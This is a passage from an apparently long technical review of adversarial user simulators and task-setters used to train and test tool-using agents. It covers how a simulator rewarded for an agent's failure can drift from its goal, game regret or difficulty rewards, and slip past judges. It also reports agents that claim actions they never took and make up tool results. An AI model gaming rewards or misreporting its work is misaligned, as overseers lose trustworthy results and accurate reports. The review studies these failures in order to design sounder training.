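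In EAU, Cai and colleagues let their supervising model make training harder only when the agent's recent success rate has reached 80%. The system rejected four proposed changes to the turn limit because the agent hadn't reached that rate. When the supervisor later cut the limit from ten turns to six, the pass score fell by 0.246, and the supervisor reversed the change. The supervisor also earns no reward when the agent fails, which removes the direct incentive for sabotage. The 80% rule by itself controls only when training gets harder, so it wouldn't prevent a bad kind of difficulty.

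### Training customers alongside the agent

Yu and colleagues went further and trained a group of simulated users together with the agent. They tested the method on a persuasion task, a cooperation benchmark and τ²-bench. The method raised the agent's success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 14%, compared with up to 9% from varying a single simulator's replies. They found a similar gain with real people.

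So training the customer isn't always harmful. The trained customers were meant to stop the agent from adapting to one simulator's habits, and a varied group may do that without any of them being especially difficult. But better agent scores don't show whether the customers kept their goals, so we can learn little from them about the incentive to drift.

No published experiment seems to use reinforcement learning to train a τ-bench customer to make agents fail. The closest is StressSim, which searches for instructions that make the customer harder to serve, without changing either model. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) built it in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* to test agents with customers who are difficult but still want what their scripts specify.

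### Searching for customers who make agents fail

In StressSim, GPT-5.4-nano plays the customer in three steps. It updates a list of the goals that remain, plans the next message and then writes it. For each task, another model repeatedly rewrites the instructions for the planning step, tries them in conversations with the agent and keeps the versions with the highest scores. The search uses 20 conversations per task. Each conversation's score is:

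$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta(1 - C)$$

S_j is 1 if the agent completed sub-task j, and C is 1 if the conversation was valid. A conversation is valid only if the customer states or confirms every necessary detail before the agent supplies it. A language model must also judge the customer to be natural, consistent, willing to make progress, not too repetitive and still pursuing the goal.

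The penalty β is 5. The first term can vary by at most 1, so by the condition above, β is large enough if the judge flags drifting conversations at least 20 percentage points more often than faithful ones. Sharma and colleagues also varied β on MultiWOZ, the travel and restaurant benchmark. Raising it from 2 to 10 increased the share of valid conversations from 90% to 98% and the agent's pass^4 from 34% to 42%. Both increases are in the expected direction, but with 50 tasks, the increase in valid conversations amounts to only four conversations.

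On τ-bench, the search made agents much less reliable:

| Agent and domain | Pass^1, standard customer | Pass^1, StressSim | Pass^4, standard customer | Pass^4, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, retail | 55.2% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, retail | 58.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, retail | 48.0% | 33.2% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2.6, airline | 40.8% | 34.8% | 20.0% | 7.2% |
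| Gemini 3.8 Flash, airline | 38.0% | 28.8% | 24.4% | 7.6% |

These scores exclude conversations that the judge found invalid, which Sharma and colleagues replaced with new attempts. Even before the search began, the scores with the standard customer were low for such recent agents. GPT-5, for comparison, passed about 82% of retail tasks in τ²-bench. The agents used little reasoning here, but the small model playing the customer may also have caused many of these failures.

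With StressSim, Gemini still passed 67% of retail tasks in at least one of four attempts, but that doesn't rule out sabotage by the simulated customer. If the customer ruined half of its conversations at random, a perfect agent would still pass about 94% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only about 6% in all four.

How much of the fall is due to hidden drift depends on how often the judge approved invalid conversations. Two people checked 100 conversations, about half of which the judge had marked invalid. The judge had caught 88% of the invalid conversations by one annotator's labels and 94% by the other's. But StressSim's customers produce far fewer invalid conversations than this sample contains, so the share of approved conversations that were invalid matters more. The published figures imply that one annotator rejected 5 of the 51 approved conversations (about 10%) and the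 other rejected 3 (about 6%).

If the same held for the final tests and every one of these conversations failed, hidden errors would account for at most 10 of the 20 points that Gemini lost in retail. The judge rejected about 5% of StressSim's first attempts, so by this estimate it caught only 30% to 45% of all invalid conversations. That detection rate is still high enough for a penalty of 5, on average.

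The judge may be much worse at catching some kinds of drift, because the published prompt for judging the customer's behaviour contains the conversation but not the script. The separate check for necessary details should catch an Ivan who never mentions a gift card. But it would probably approve an Ivan who asks for one, is told no and accepts a credit card, and a judge without the script would take him for a flexible customer. For this kind of drift, c may be barely higher than f, and no value of β would prevent it.

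One of the published τ-bench failures may be a case of this. The simulated customer, Mei Davis, first asks to return a broken office chair, then asks to exchange it for "the same item". The agent says an exchange must be for a different version of the chair, and the customer picks a black one. The agent then says it has ordered the black chair, but its tool call exchanges the broken chair for an identical one. Sharma and colleagues present this as an agent failure, and the agent did misreport its action. But if "the same item" came from the script, the customer had already given up part of its goal by choosing the black chair.

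In a MultiWOZ conversation, a customer books a restaurant for Sunday at noon and then asks about a time on Monday without saying that the question is about a train. The agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday and tells the customer, who carries on arranging the train and never objects. The agent made the first mistake, but a customer who still wanted lunch on Sunday would presumably have complained.

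Other failures are clearly the agent's fault, regardless of how the customer behaves. In one, Isabella Johansson wants to return a kettle and a keyboard, but not the pet bed, from an order sent to Texas by mistake. Kimi K2.6 says several times that it has submitted the return, but it never calls the tool to do so.

The most common tactic in the optimised τ-bench instructions, used in about a third of them, was to have the customer hold back a detail or a later request until a certain point in the conversation. This is legitimate, since scripts often require it anyway. Another 14% had the customer change or withhold their intention just before confirming an action. This is fine if the script calls for a change of mind, as Mei Davis's does when she switches from a return to an exchange, but otherwise it is goal drift at an especially bad time.

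The best evidence that StressSim found real weaknesses comes from testing its instructions on other agents. A customer that simply sabotages tasks should make any agent fail. Instructions optimised against GPT-5.4-nano lowered Gemini's pass^4 in retail from 32.0% to 18.4%, but they had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 29.6% with the standard customer and 26.4% with these instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.4% with instructions optimised against Gemini. Its score fell sharply, to 11.2%, only with instructions optimised against GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

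Reinforcement learning would put much more pressure on the customer than a search of 20 conversations per task. Doubling the search to 40 left the share of valid conversations at 100%, but the search had to satisfy the same judge that measured validity.

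## PAIRED and SCOPE: denying reward for impossible tasks

StressSim subtracts a penalty when a judge finds a conversation invalid. In PAIRED and SCOPE, one model sets tasks for another, and the task-setter's reward is instead designed so that an impossible task earns nothing. PAIRED compares two agents on the same task, while SCOPE checks the task before any agent attempts it.

### Mazes with no way out

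Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained an agent to find its way through mazes that another model, the adversary, designed. On a 13 by 13 grid, the adversary placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. An adversary that earns reward only when the agent does badly can wall off the goal, and this happened in some of the mazes.

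Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), adds a second agent. The learner is called the protagonist (P) and the second agent the antagonist (A). Both attempt the same maze θ, and the adversary's reward is the regret, the gap between their results:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

U is the total reward that an agent collects. If the maze has no route to the goal, both agents and the adversary get 0. The adversary gets a positive reward only when the antagonist does better than the learner. Agents also get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the learner still fails. As the learner improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes.

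Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. These are the success rates on the two hardest:

| How the training mazes were made | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary rewarded for the learner's failure | 10% | 0% |
| At random | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, so the 18% is only nine successes. A second experiment, in which the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, gave a similar result. The researchers gradually raised the force the adversary could use. At full strength, the adversary rewarded for the robot's failure drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary left the task feasible.

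Regret gives the adversary no reward for impossible tasks, but it also gives no guidance on how to make possible ones. When Dennis and colleagues tried a different way of placing the walls, agents learned to solve routes of only about 2 steps instead of about 15. They suspect the untrained adversary was producing mostly impossible mazes, which all received zero reward and so gave it nothing to learn from.

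### Later criticism of regret

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a problem they call regret stagnation. In their example, an agent reaches a T-junction and must turn left or right with no clue to where the goal is. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so the agent averages 0 by guessing. An agent that knew the answer would get 1, so the regret is 1, and training cannot reduce it. In ordinary mazes, where the agent could still improve, regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-junctions, and the agent may never see the mazes it could learn from. They propose holding the agent's behaviour fixed on the highest-regret levels and repeating the contest on the rest.

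A second criticism is that the usual estimates of regret are poor. *No Regrets* (2024) tested ways of choosing training levels for a simulated navigation task. One was to prefer levels where the agent had a high failure rate, which is the plain reward for failure. This matched the best method in the study when the pool contained only solvable levels, but it did badly with an unrestricted pool because it favoured unsolvable levels. Rewarding failure may therefore be fairly safe once the impossible tasks have been removed, at least when a task stays the same between attempts.

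### Regret with a simulated customer

No published experiment seems to use regret to train a simulated customer, so the cases below are reasoning from PAIRED's formula, not reported results.

If the customer ruins every conversation, both agents fail and regret is zero. This improves on rewarding failure, which would give such a customer the highest possible score.

Suppose instead that the customer ruins half of its conversations at random, and that both agents are otherwise perfect. Each passes 50% of the time on average, so the true regret is still zero. But Dennis and colleagues don't estimate regret from two averages. To reduce noise, they subtract the learner's average from the antagonist's best run:

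$$\text{Regret} \approx \max_i U(\tau_i^A) - \text{mean}_i\, U(\tau_i^P)$$

Here τ stands for a single run. Comparing the antagonist's best run with the learner's average makes sense in a maze, where one success proves that a route exists and the walls don't move between runs. With this customer, though, the best of the antagonist's four runs succeeds about 94% of the time, while the learner averages 50%. The estimated regret is therefore about 0.44, even though neither agent is at fault.

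More generally, if the customer ruins a share x of conversations and the antagonist gets n runs, the estimate averages:

$$(1 - x^n) - (1 - x) = x - x^n$$

With four runs, this peaks at about 0.47, when the customer ruins 63% of conversations. With eight runs, the peak rises to 0.65. Extra runs would normally make an estimate more reliable, but here they increase the reward the customer can get from sabotage.

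Comparing two averages removes most of this error. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with one model that writes training environments as computer programs and also learns to solve them. The second agent is the same model with a hint. Regret is the model's average reward over 16 attempts with the hint minus its average over 16 without it. The system sets negative values to zero, so chance differences no longer cancel out. With the customer who ruins half of its conversations, two perfect agents would still show an average regret of about 0.07.

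A bigger problem for simulated customers is that regret has a weight of only 0.4 in SPADE's final reward. The other 0.6 rewards environments in which the agent succeeds 40% to 60% of the time, and a customer can reach that range by ruining half of its conversations. SPADE avoids this because its tool-use tasks have no live customer. Instead, the model writes three to five user instructions in advance, each with its own check, and the agent receives them one at a time. Fixing the instructions in advance prevents errors such as forgetting a gift card, but leaves no way to answer an unexpected question.

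A customer could also treat the two agents differently. In PAIRED, both agents face the same maze. In the robot experiment, the adversary chooses its forces without seeing what either robot does, and applies the same ones to both. But a simulated customer reads each agent's messages before it replies. If the two agents write differently, the customer could follow the script with the antagonist and end the conversation early with the learner. The antagonist would then always pass and the learner would always fail, giving a regret of 1 by either estimate. PAIRED's basic algorithm also rewards the antagonist for regret, so training could teach the antagonist to use a phrase that the customer recognises.

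Regret also fails when a conversation is unfair but not impossible. If Ivan Hernandez's simulator forgets the gift card and asks to cancel, an agent can still pass by refusing. An antagonist trained on many such conversations might learn to refuse cancellations, while the learner cancels as asked and fails. The adversary would then earn a regret of 1 even though the learner handled the conversation correctly.

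This is also a T-junction of the kind Beukman and colleagues describe. The forgetful Ivan can send exactly the same messages as a customer whose script does call for a cancellation. No agent can tell the two apart, so whatever it does will be wrong for one of them.

### SCOPE's quality gates

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) checks each task before rewarding the model that wrote it. It starts with three copies of the same small language model. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia document, searches for related material and writes an open-ended task, such as a question to answer at length or a plan to draw up. The Solver sees only the task and must search for the information it needs. The Judge, which stays fixed throughout training, writes grading criteria based on the document and scores the Solver's answers from 0 to 1.

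In one example, an early Challenger generated a question about which hurricane the cargo ship El Faro was near when it sank. By the third round of training, its question was whether the loss was unavoidable or a preventable failure, which the source document alone couldn't settle.

The Judge applies two quality gates. The first asks whether a researcher could tell which people, places or works the task refers to. "John Smith" alone would fail, but John Smith's role in the Jamestown colony would pass. The second gate asks whether the task is related to the source document. With the published settings, the Challenger's reward is:

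$$R = 0.5F + Q\,(1 - 2|\bar{g} - 0.5|)$$

F is a score for correct formatting, from 0 to 1. Q is 1 if the task passes both gates and 0 if it doesn't, and ḡ is the Solver's mean score over eight attempts. The reward for difficulty is therefore highest when the Solver averages 0.5, but a task that fails either gate gets none of it. Before training the Solver, the system also discards tasks whose mean score over four attempts is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

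To see whether these parts mattered, Kwan and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B without them. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks after three rounds:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Full SCOPE | 43.1 |
| Challenger fixed after the first round | 40.5 |
| No quality gates | 37.4 |

Without the gates, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks unrelated to its source document. The Solver still got middling scores on them, so these tasks earned the difficulty reward without teaching it much.

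The version without gates performed about as well as full SCOPE for two rounds and fell behind only in the third, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem. It also ended up below the version with the fixed Challenger, which had trained with the gates in the first round. In this setting, the Solver did better with a Challenger that stopped learning than with one that kept learning from a faulty reward. SEAD's results with a fixed and a trained restaurant owner suggest the same. But Kwan and colleagues removed both gates together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. They also don't report how often the gates misjudge a task.

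### Checks by program and by demonstration

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses checks that a program can run. The task-setter writes a request, a list of tools and the correct tool call. It receives a reward of 0.4 if the correct tool is on the list, 0.4 if the call includes every required argument, and 0.2 if the values in the call appear in the request. The last check could catch the missing payment methods in some τ-bench scripts.

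Tool-R0 also gives no difficulty reward if the solver fails all eight attempts at a task, because the task may be impossible. But it may just be hard. A solver that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts. In principle, a good enough second agent, as in PAIRED, or a good enough hint, as in SPADE, can distinguish these cases. Removing the difficulty reward lowered the solver's average accuracy from 47.8% to 43.5%, but Acikgoz and colleagues didn't test the system without the validity checks, so it isn't clear how much those contribute.

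The strongest of these checks is in *Explorer-Zero*, where Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) make the task-setter complete its own task. It explores an environment, such as a set of simulated everyday apps, carries out a task and describes what it did. The system saves the resulting state as the answer key. An invalid proposal earns no reward. Before the solver is trained, a filter also removes tasks whose descriptions mention apps or objects that don't appear in the task-setter's demonstration.

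The expected end state must be reachable, because the task-setter has already reached it, though the description could still be too vague to lead another agent there. In the app environment, agents trained on demonstrated tasks passed 45.8% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 29.5% for agents whose task-setter wrote tasks without trying them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proving a task possible, because the answer keys also differed. Without a demonstration, the system used the most common end state among the solver's own attempts as the answer key. Adding credit for intermediate steps raised the score to 59.7%.

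### A sound script and a spoiled conversation

These checks suit tasks that are complete before the agent starts. A maze's walls stay in place, and SCOPE's Solver gets the same text on every attempt. A simulated customer's messages differ in each run and are written after the gate approves the script, so the gate can't check the message that drops the gift card condition.

Ivan's task would probably pass every check described here. The order number identifies the order, the script specifies what he wants and what he will refuse, and the expected end state is reachable because it is the same as the starting state. Yet all four versions of Ivan begin with this script, and only one keeps to his goal. A demonstration wouldn't help much either, because it would show only that the simulator kept to the goal in that one run.

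Under SCOPE's formula, using such a gate to train the simulated customer would reward it for ruining conversations. The simulator doesn't write its own script, so when the script is sound, Q is 1 whatever the simulator says later. Apart from formatting, the simulator can then raise its reward only through the difficulty term. If the agent is perfect, the simulator can earn the maximum reward by ruining half of its conversations.

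The window from 0.2 to 0.8 would keep that task too, because its average score is 0.5. The window can also favour tasks with occasional drift, since it discards any task that the agent passes every time. Training filters that drop groups with identical rewards can have the same effect.

Checking scripts is still worthwhile, since even a simulator that follows its script perfectly can't fix a faulty task. But catching drift requires a gate that checks the conversation against the script, either during the conversation or afterward.

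Even then, withholding the reward may not be enough. If a simulator earns 1 whenever the agent fails, withholding that reward is equivalent to a penalty of 1. Suppose drift always makes the agent fail, the gate raises no false alarms, and the agent passes 90% of faithful conversations. The gate must then catch more than 90% of the drift to deter it.

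## Non-collaborative simulators: difficult users who keep their goal

Another way to make simulated customers difficult without rewarding drift is to leave the customer model untrained, choose its difficult behaviors in advance, and add software that makes sure the agent still gets all the information the task requires. A simulated customer such as Ivan Hernandez could then shout, ramble or send half-finished messages and still hold out for a gift card refund. The task would remain solvable, so if one agent failed it, a better agent could have passed.

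Difficult simulated customers don't reliably keep their goal by themselves. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark whose customers have traits such as impatience. They followed the standard used in the 2025 audit of τ²-bench and found critical errors in 244 conversations (28%), compared with 6% to 13% in that audit.

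### Four behaviours and a checklist

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a simulator with four difficult behaviours, taken from marketing research and from records of people talking to chatbots.

| Behaviour | What the simulator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable services | Adds three requests that the agent's tools can't fulfil | Asks for a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option |
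| Digressions | Adds unrelated remarks and complains if the agent ignores them | Asks about golf records while booking a hotel |
| Impatience | Insults, threatens or hurries the agent after a failure or delay | Threatens legal action over a missing Welsh restaurant |
| Incomplete utterances | Shortens messages or cuts them off | "Exchange to large r" |

All four are built on a cooperative customer, played by GPT-4.1-mini with much the same prompt as in τ-bench. Before the conversation, the system splits the customer's goal into separate pieces of information. For example, Aarav Garcia wants to move his Atlanta-to-Philadelphia trip by a day. His five pieces are his user ID, the route, the new day, the cheapest economy fare and a refund to the original payment method.

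After each customer message, a second model call marks which pieces it conveyed. If the customer tries to end the conversation before conveying every piece, the system keeps it open and adds the missing pieces to the message. Once the customer has conveyed everything, another call checks whether this is a sensible moment to stop. For example, if a customer writes "Yes, please go ahead" and adds the stop marker, the system deletes the marker so that the agent can make the booking. These checks are meant to prevent the premature terminations that ruined conversations in the τ²-bench audit.

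The system adds difficult behaviour to the customer's cooperative messages. For digressions, it picks a random persona, writes a remark that suits it and merges the remark with the cooperative message. For impatience, each failure or delay makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst, another model call rewrites the customer's messages in a sarcastic tone without changing the facts. When the system cuts a message short, it marks the lost information as unsent, so the customer still has to provide it.

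### Checking that everything arrived

GPT-4o-mini then checked the finished conversations for each piece of the goal. If any piece was missing, Shim and colleagues reran the conversation until every piece was present.

In one round of 1,230 conversations, the check flagged 37 (3%). In 18 of those, the customer had said everything but the checker missed it, for instance by failing to connect "Visa" with "credit card". In another 10, the customer left out a fallback that never became relevant, and in the remaining 9, the customer left out background details such as an interest in gaming. So none of the 37 clearly deprived the agent of something it needed. Rerunning the 10 with unused fallbacks could bias the results slightly, because a fallback often goes unmentioned when the agent has met the first request.

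Shim and colleagues also compared the checker with one human annotator on 40 conversations and found a correlation of 0.77, which is reasonable agreement. But the checker tests only whether the customer stated each fact. If Ivan asks for a gift card refund and then settles for a credit card refund, the checker still counts the gift card request as stated.

Something similar happens in one of their published conversations, where a customer wants a restaurant table for seven. The agent says the limit is six, and the customer agrees to two bookings, for six people and for one. The agent's instructions call for exactly one booking of each kind, so the customer has probably accepted an outcome that fails. The conversation would still pass the delivery check, because the customer asked for seven.

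### How far success fell

The tests used 89 booking scenarios from MultiWOZ and 157 tasks from τ-bench, with four runs of each. These are the agents' success rates:

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MultiWOZ | 23.6% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 26.7% | 14.7% |
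| Qwen3-235B, MultiWOZ | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, MultiWOZ | 48.3% | 47.2% | 27.2% | 41.0% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MultiWOZ | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, τ-bench | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, τ-bench | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, τ-bench | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
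| Llama-3.1-70B, τ-bench | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |

Digressions lowered success the most, by an average of 29% relative to the cooperative customer. The average drop was about 18% for incomplete utterances, 12% for unavailable services and 11% for impatience. GPT-4.1-mini handled single behaviours well but not pairs. On τ-bench, a customer who was both impatient and digressive lowered its success from 45.5% to 33.8%.

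The behaviours led to different mistakes. When customers digressed, agents more often failed to make a required change. GPT-4.1-mini made this error 243 times on τ-bench, up from 176. When customers asked for unavailable services on MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini kept looking up documentation it had already read, while Qwen3-235B made up tool results more than three times as often as usual. Incomplete messages led several agents to invent parameter names for the tools, though rarely on τ-bench, where the agent has the full tool documentation from the start. Agents apologised more to impatient customers, which used up steps. On MultiWOZ, apologies rose from 3% to 25% of Qwen3-30B's messages.

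All five agents are now old. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 models from the first half of 2025. Xie and colleagues tested the four behaviours on two newer agents, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In airline and retail, the behaviours lowered the score in 6 of 16 comparisons, raised it in 7 and left it unchanged in 3, which looks mostly like chance. In telecom, digressions still lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.2 points and DeepSeek's by 10.2.

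Sharma and colleagues, who used the same behaviours as a comparison for StressSim, report similarly mixed results. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 58.8% of retail runs with the standard customer and between 54.4% and 62.0% with the four difficult customers. On MultiWOZ, however, requests for unavailable services cut its success rate from 94.0% to 65.2%.

Newer agents still have weaknesses, but finding them may take a search tailored to each agent. Xie and colleagues built such a search, TIPER, which rewrites the simulated customer's manner over several rounds and rejects a version if too many of the agent's failures come from the customer breaking the task. In telecom, it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 81.5% to 56.2%, and none of the failed runs contained a critical simulator error. Blinded human auditors reviewed 150 failures that had passed the automatic check. They judged the task valid in 148 and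 could identify an agent error in 143 of those.

This is the best evidence so far that a customer can be very hard to serve without being impossible. Removing the rejection step made the search less effective, with a drop of only 10.5 points. However, the difficulty depended on which model played the customer. When DeepSeek or Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4, the same instructions lowered the agent's score by less than 5 points in telecom.

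### Which behaviours leave the task winnable

Incomplete utterances have the clearest safeguard. The customer who wrote "Exchange to large r" later asks for the large-room air purifier with a HEPA filter and night mode, so the agent gets the details it needs.

Digressions also don't change the user's goal, but they use up the agent's 30 steps. GPT-4.1-nano ran out of steps and failed in 44% of MultiWOZ conversations with digressions, compared with 15% of cooperative ones. Raising the limit to 50 steps increased its success rate with digressing users only from 9.8% to 12.6%, so the limit wasn't the main problem.

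For unavailable services, the customer is instructed to include the extra requests only if the agent can fulfil them. The expected database doesn't change, and the agent can pass by declining them. However, some of the generated requests read like conditions on the original task. One customer wants a train with wheelchair access, and another wants to compare the sound quality of earbuds before deciding on an exchange. If the simulator treats such a request as essential, it may turn down the correct booking.

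The safeguards for keeping the goal are weakest with impatient customers. The system adds any missing parts of the goal before a customer can leave, but the instructions for checking the ending accept a customer who wants to stop "out of anger". An angry customer could therefore leave after stating the last fact but before the agent has acted, and the conversation would still pass the delivery check. Shim and colleagues don't report how often this happens. It can't have ruined many conversations that GPT-4.1-mini would otherwise have passed on τ-bench, because its success rate there was almost unchanged with impatient customers, though weaker agents may provoke more anger.

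A simulated customer who never accepts the agent's answer can also make an agent fail despite doing everything right, because tasks left unsolved at the step limit count as failures. In one published airline conversation, the customer demands compensation for a ticket that the agent says it can't refund under the airline's policy. The transcript stops after the agent's 25th reply, with the customer still complaining.

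Later checks of these customers gave conflicting results. Xie and colleagues looked for critical simulator errors among failed runs, and the share was 5% or lower in 28 of 32 combinations of behaviour, agent and domain. The two highest shares, 21.4% and 10.0%, were for impatience. Sharma and colleagues approved far fewer conversations at the first attempt. With GPT-5.4-nano as the retail agent, their judge accepted 46% of conversations with impatient customers, compared with 86% with standard ones. Their judge also assesses the customer's manner, so it may reject an angry customer who has kept the goal.

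### When part of the reply never arrives

*Not Every User Says It All* tests a different difficulty, in which the customer speaks clearly but the agent doesn't hear everything. A program splits each customer reply into sentences and, with a fixed probability, replaces each one with the marker "inaudible". The opening message is always left intact. The simulator's input still contains its own full messages, with no sign of what the agent missed.

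The experiment trained two small agents, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, with GRPO on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The table compares training on complete replies with training at a masking rate of 40%:

| Agent and benchmark | Complete training, complete test | Complete training, masked test | Masked training, masked test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, τ²-bench | 53.9% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
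| Qwen3.5-4B, ToolWOZ | 85.5% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, τ²-bench | 40.2% | 33.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ToolWOZ | 74.9% | 63.7% | 62.1% |

Masking hurt every agent's performance, and training with masked replies didn't reliably help. It gave the 2B agent a 5.6-point advantage on τ²-bench, but that is within the noise. Mixing masking rates or raising the rate gradually didn't produce gains beyond the noise either.

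The paper's explanation is that masking removes information on which the reward depends, unlike a blurred picture or a misspelt word. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole story, because the agent could usually get the information back. On τ²-bench, when masking hid an order number or another identifying detail, the agent asked about it 76% of the time, and 94% of those gaps closed. Only 2.8% of training conversations had a gap that never closed. These scored 28.9 points lower, but lost identifiers explain only about one point of the 4B agent's 12.7-point fall. (The count doesn't cover lost conditions, such as Ivan's insistence on a gift card.)

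STAGPO, a different training method, also did better on the same kind of conversations. The agent notes before each action what the task needs and what is missing, and training compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. On ToolWOZ, the 4B agent trained this way with masked replies passed 81.5% of masked tests, compared with 74.8% for ordinary GRPO. But STAGPO with complete replies reached 80.8%, so most of the gain came from the method and a short round of imitation training beforehand, and little came from practising on masked replies.

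This suggests that exposure to bad conversations doesn't by itself teach an agent to handle them. GRPO credits every turn equally, so it doesn't distinguish failures caused by a lost sentence from failures caused by the agent's own choices. The same problem arises in episodes that no agent could pass, where the agent's choices can't be the cause of failure. Few of the episodes here were clearly unwinnable, though, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about that case.

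It is even less informative about drift, because the customer's goal never changes. The agent can see that something is missing and usually gets the right answer if it asks, whereas the forgetful Ivan leaves no such gap. On ToolWOZ, the program also masks the same sentence positions in every attempt at a task, but a simulator may drift in one attempt and not in the next. The masking also doesn't respond to the agent, which a simulator rewarded for the agent's failures could learn to do.

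Shim and colleagues had more success training on difficult customers who eventually say everything. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations. When the data contained only cooperative customers, the model passed 61.2% of tests with unavailable requests and 73.0% of tests with incomplete messages. When difficult customers made up 60% of the same amount of data, those figures rose to 85.7% and 78.4%. The model was trained to imitate only GPT-4.1-mini's successes, so its data excluded every unwinnable conversation. Because of this difference in method, the gain can't be attributed to customers eventually giving all their information alone.

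### Writing the contradiction into the task

A simulator that never drifts can't test how an agent treats a confused person, and the studies with human customers found that real people do lose track. None of the four behaviours covers a customer who contradicts himself, and *Not Every User Says It All* lists inconsistent and mistaken users among the cases it didn't study.

The objection correctly identifies a gap, but accidental drift is a poor way to fill it. Even when a good agent asks the customer about the conflict and follows the answer, the benchmark still grades the agent against the original outcome.

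A task author could instead plan the contradiction and give it a matching end state. Suppose two tasks begin with the same messages, in which Ivan refuses a credit card refund and then asks to cancel the order anyway. In the first task he has misspoken, and he keeps the order if the agent mentions his earlier refusal. In the second he has changed his mind, and the order should be cancelled. An agent that always cancels or always refuses passes only one of the tasks, while an agent that asks about the conflict can pass both.

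The scripts must also specify how Ivan responds if the agent only asks for a routine confirmation. If the Ivan who misspoke says yes, the task tests whether the agent notices the conflict without help. The task is easier if he corrects himself. The agent can succeed in either version, but the author has to choose one, or the simulator's response will vary between runs.

Such tasks could also correct the habit of acting without the customer's confirmation, which the ordinary check encourages. On τ²-bench, when masking hid the customer's yes, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B went ahead anyway 18% of the time. After training with complete replies, it did so 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final database, so the agent got no credit for asking. With the paired scripts, an agent that skipped the question would fail one of the two tasks.

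Parts of this design already exist in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which schedules in advance when a simulated user will switch tasks or revise a detail. Its most important rule is that the last turn must end on the original intent, so the answer key stays valid however much the user wavers. But an agent can pass by applying each update correctly, without ever questioning the user. The rule also needs care when actions are irreversible, since a correction in the last turn doesn't help if the agent has already cancelled the order.

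In AppWorld-UL, Chen and colleagues found that agents often failed to notice that a task was unsolvable or underspecified, or made up the missing details instead of asking. StressSim's planner can add a deliberate customer mistake. But its judge requires the customer to be consistent, and the expected end state stays the same, so the mistake is fair only if the customer corrects it in time.

The simulator may forget to make a planned contradiction or resolve it the wrong way, but a judge with the script can then identify the error. Planning also covers only the kinds of confusion that the author has thought of. Some customers never work out what they want, and an author can't write a correct end state for them.
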